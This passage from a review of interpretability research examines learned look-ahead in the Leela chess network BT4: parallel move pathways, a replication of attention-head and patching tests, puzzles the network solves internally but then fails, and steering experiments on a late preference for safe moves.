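| Confident: probabilities at least 80 points apart | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused: at most 20 points apart | 8.39% | 15 |
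| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Cohesion was higher than coupling in every group of positions, at 67.1% versus 1.8% in confident ones. Lin and colleagues call this "parallel reasoning", meaning that the network works on different candidate moves in the same pass, mostly with separate features that have little influence on each other.

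This result, from a different network and method, fits the finding that L12H12 handles each branch separately. But each pathway corresponds to a first move, not a line of play, and may consist entirely of features that describe the current position. The measures therefore don't show whether the network considers a separate continuation for each candidate. If anything, low coupling suggests that the network does little to compare the candidates before the final step.

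The separation is also clearest in the positions least relevant to this question, where the two moves' probabilities are at least 80 points apart and the second move therefore has at most 10%. The confused positions are closer to the two-branch puzzles, and their pathways share about five times as many features. Some of the separation may again be arithmetic. When two moves have similar probabilities, a feature that strongly supports one tends to lower the probability of the other. If the ranking favours features that support a move, the two lists will differ for that reason alone.

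Individual positions give more evidence about future moves. Lin and colleagues traced BT4's knight sacrifice on g6 and found features for a rook attack on h4, and others that pass this information back to g6. This agrees with the 2024 account of the same puzzle. In another position, the pathway for a queen check includes a feature for the opponent's threat of mate, which the check also prevents. This indicates that the network takes account of what the opponent could do, but it doesn't show that the network works through several replies.

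One of their cases shows that separate pathways can fall far short of a sound comparison of moves. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. BT4 rarely fails this way; it solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. Lin and colleagues traced this failure to White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with the mate. When they removed the contribution of the feature that detects this pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network gives too much weight to the pawn's role in White's defence. Defence does not matter after checkmate, so a procedure that compared the outcomes of the three moves would have chosen the mate.

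## Replication, and cases where the network finds the move but does not play it

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solves, which guaranteed that it would play the move its look-ahead supports. Sandmann and colleagues also examined puzzles that it fails. In many of these, the same mechanism seems to operate even though the network plays a different move. The first version of their paper, posted in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, covered only how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. The current version, from autumn 2026, includes the repeat of the 2024 tests.

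### Reading a move from every layer

The network normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. To get them earlier, Sandmann and colleagues adapted a technique called the logit lens. They run the network up to a chosen layer, set to zero everything that later attention heads and feed-forward networks would add, and apply the network's last step. They keep each later layer's rescaling because the last step is designed for rescaled vectors. This method trains no new parameters. A decoder trained to predict the final output would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that they were looking for.

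When these readouts play chess against each other, the later ones generally play better. Their ratings are 993 at layer 5, 1,117 at layer 11, 1,356 at layer 12 and 1,670 at layer 13, compared with 2,268 for the full network. (Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.) The sharp rise begins at layer 12, which contains the head L12H12. This fits the idea that the head delivers information about future moves, but other parts of these layers could also explain the rise.

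The preferred move can change several times in one position. In one puzzle, Black wins with a knight sacrifice on g3, followed by a rook move to h6 that gives mate. The knight sacrifice leads at layer 6. At layer 9, a queen check on g1 that loses the queen leads with 49%, but it falls to 3% by layer 12. The network finding a refutation would explain the drop, but the readout doesn't show what caused it.

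At layer 12, the rook move to h6 leads with 52%, but the knight sacrifice then regains the lead and ends at 88%. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the rook move might be attractive as an immediate move because it pins a pawn. But it is also the third half-move of the solution, so the readout may be picking up a future move stored on h6 and showing it as a candidate for the current move. A move that leads at an intermediate layer may therefore not be the one the network has settled on.

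In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move leads at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. To collect these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as in 2024, but also required the network to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the preceding moves had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles (44%), the correct move still leads at the penultimate layer. In the rest, it has already lost the lead by then, and in some of those it may have led only briefly by chance.

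Forgotten puzzles also occur in the four other Leela networks that Sandmann and colleagues checked, which differ in size and training.

### Repeating the 2024 tests

Sandmann and colleagues repeated three of the 2024 tests: patching, cutting the L12H12 connection, and probing. They used the original network with its game history, but patching the fine-tuned version from 2024 gave qualitatively the same results. On solved puzzles the probe reached 90%, close to the 2024 figure.

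A second group successfully replicated the results, but the replication isn't fully independent. It uses the same network, the same weaker network for filtering, the same puzzle database and software built on the 2024 code. The results held with a new selection of puzzles and with the game history restored, but the replication might not reveal an error in the shared software.

The 2024 threshold of 10% for corrupted positions doesn't suit forgotten puzzles, because the correct move often starts with a low probability. Sandmann and colleagues instead required the correct move's log odds to fall by at least 1. They discarded puzzles without a suitable corruption and those in which the relevant squares coincide, which left 5,597 forgotten puzzles for patching.

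Look-ahead counted as present in a puzzle if patching the third half-move's target square did more damage than 95% of patches on random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles, 85.9% met this standard. The test is easier to pass than the 2024 one, which compared the target square with the most influential other square in each puzzle. A square where a strong move can land may well matter more than a random square even in a network that doesn't look ahead, so the 85.9% is better read as the share of puzzles in which the target square is unusually important.

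Cutting connections gives more specific evidence. In over a tenth of the forgotten puzzles, zeroing the L12H12 entry from the third target square to the first reduced the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5, similar to the 2024 result. But this does not show that the entry helped put the correct move in the lead at an earlier layer. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the entry in the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead is present and the correct move leads at the penultimate layer, then read the move from that layer again.

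| Attention entries set to zero | Correct move loses the lead | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third to first target square in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| The same connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| The strongest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

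The correct move has a median probability of only 39% at this layer, so a small disturbance can sometimes make another move more likely, which explains why even the control cuts remove it from first place fairly often. The last column is less sensitive to near-ties and shows a larger difference between the look-ahead connection and the controls. These figures are the best evidence that the network often finds the correct move in forgotten puzzles by looking ahead.

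In more than half of the 2,068 puzzles, the correct move keeps its lead after both cuts. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the information may reach the first target square by other paths, which would make 44.4% a lower bound. Simpler rules may also explain the move's lead in some of these puzzles.

The probe predicted the third half-move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues gave it the target square of the correct first move, because the network's own choice would have pointed to the wrong square. Part of the gap may be unrelated to look-ahead, because the forgotten set is little more than a third the size of the solved set, and probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

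### Cruz's heads and the claims nobody has retested

Sandmann and colleagues made the same cut in the four other heads that Cruz had singled out. On forgotten puzzles, only L12H17 and L13H3 behaved like L12H12, in that the single connection mattered far more than the rest of the head.

The lack of a visible effect in L11H10 and L11H13 is consistent with Cruz's ablations but doesn't establish what these heads do. In sets such as 111, where patching them did have an effect, the first and third target squares are the same, so there is no connection between two different squares to cut.

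The new tests of L13H3 go further than Cruz, who found this head less important than L12H12 and L12H17. The table suggests that L13H3 acts as a partial backup for L12H12, so cutting L12H12 alone understates how much the network relies on this connection.

Sandmann and colleagues confirmed that the head L12H17 makes the connection. They did not separate their puzzles by length, pattern of target squares or checkmate, so they did not confirm that it specialises in longer lines and positions without mate.

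None of these tests isolates the fifth or seventh half-move. The cuts cover only the connection from the third target square to the first, and the probe predicts only the third half-move. The patching averages use the largest effect among the target squares of the third and all later half-moves, so a large value could come from any of these squares. Taking the largest of several values also tends to raise the result. Cruz's hypothesis about ACC, ABC and AAC patterns and the weak evidence for the seventh half-move therefore remain untested on new puzzles.

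Sandmann and colleagues also did not repeat Cruz's two-branch experiment or the 2024 ablation of piece movement heads.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post from December, announces a reproduction of the 2024 findings with lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela networks, but so far it adds no evidence. The post explains the experiments, but its sections for attention patterns, probing and patching read "Empty for now". lczerolens' *Tutorials* include a notebook of the same name, also listed without results.

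Most research on other chess networks addresses different questions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), for example, uses head ablation on the Maia-3 network to find which layers matter at different skill levels.

### Why the solution loses its lead

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a forcing move (a capture, a check or a sacrifice). In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that a general preference for safe play overrides the solution in the last layers.

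They measured this preference with Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose hand-written evaluation has separate terms for features such as king safety and threats. For each of 10,000 positions from computer games, they calculated how much a term would change on average if the network chose its move from a given layer's probabilities:

preference at layer ℓ = Σ p_ℓ(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

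Here p_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m at layer ℓ, and c is the value of the term. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference causes the failures, they changed it directly, a method called steering. They computed the direction in which changing the network's vectors would most affect its final preference about the opponent's threats. Then they shifted all 64 vectors at the penultimate layer along that direction so that the network gave these threats less weight. The shift was large, half the length of an average vector at that layer.

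On 10,000 puzzles of varying difficulty, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the setting. Random directions improved the results far less.

However, puzzles reward forcing moves, so pushing the network towards aggression could help without removing any override. In the set of 10,000, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those in which no layer had preferred the solution. (These figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles are forgotten.) Steering must therefore do more than recover solutions that the network has already found.

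Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their terms just stand for captures, checks and sacrifices. The more closely a term tracked such moves, the better steering with it tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts.

Steering at layer 2 provides further support. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovers, the correct move's probability stays close to its unsteered values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appears only in the final layer. Early steering seems to work mainly by weakening the final layer's suppression of the correct move.

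The network may avoid these moves because a preference that works well in ordinary games carries over to positions where it does harm. This is more likely than that its training discouraged the moves directly. In training, the policy network learns to match how often the search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with the original settings, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to prefer the solution.

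The final layer is still useful overall. The penultimate layer ranks the correct move first in only 76.7% of the solved puzzles. Across the solved and forgotten sets, the final layer finds 23,601 solutions, compared with about 21,900 for the penultimate layer. Search also corrects most of the failures. The engine plays the solution in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it is limited to examining 8 positions, and in 99.1% when the limit is 2,048.

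One result complicates the claim that the network has found the win in forgotten puzzles. In the same pass that produces its choice of move, the network estimates its winning chance at only 21.6% on average. After the correct move, a new pass gives 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the first estimate reflects how the network itself would play. When they weight the winning chance after each legal move by the probability of that move, they get 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. A low estimate is therefore expected, because the network gives the winning move an average probability of only 17%. Neither output reflects a clear recognition of the win, but the low estimate doesn't show that the tactical information is missing.

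Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on a single network and don't identify the components that implement the preference for safety. Their Stockfish terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and they measure only the position one move later. There is good evidence that some overriding happens late in the network, but it is less certain, though plausible, that this reflects a preference for safety.

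### From a mechanism to a prediction

In forgotten puzzles, L12H12 carries information about the third half-move much as it does in solved ones, but the network plays a different move. Evidence of look-ahead in a position is therefore not enough to predict the network's move, as Cruz's two-branch puzzles had already suggested. The prediction also requires knowing how strongly other influences count against the move found by look-ahead.

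A wrong move is weak evidence that the network failed to look ahead, so counting how many long puzzles it solves may not show how far ahead it looks. If it fails a puzzle with seven half-moves, it may not have represented the later moves, or it may have represented them and then favoured a safer move. Reading the preferred move from every layer can help distinguish these cases, especially when combined with cutting the connections from the target squares of the fifth and seventh half-moves.
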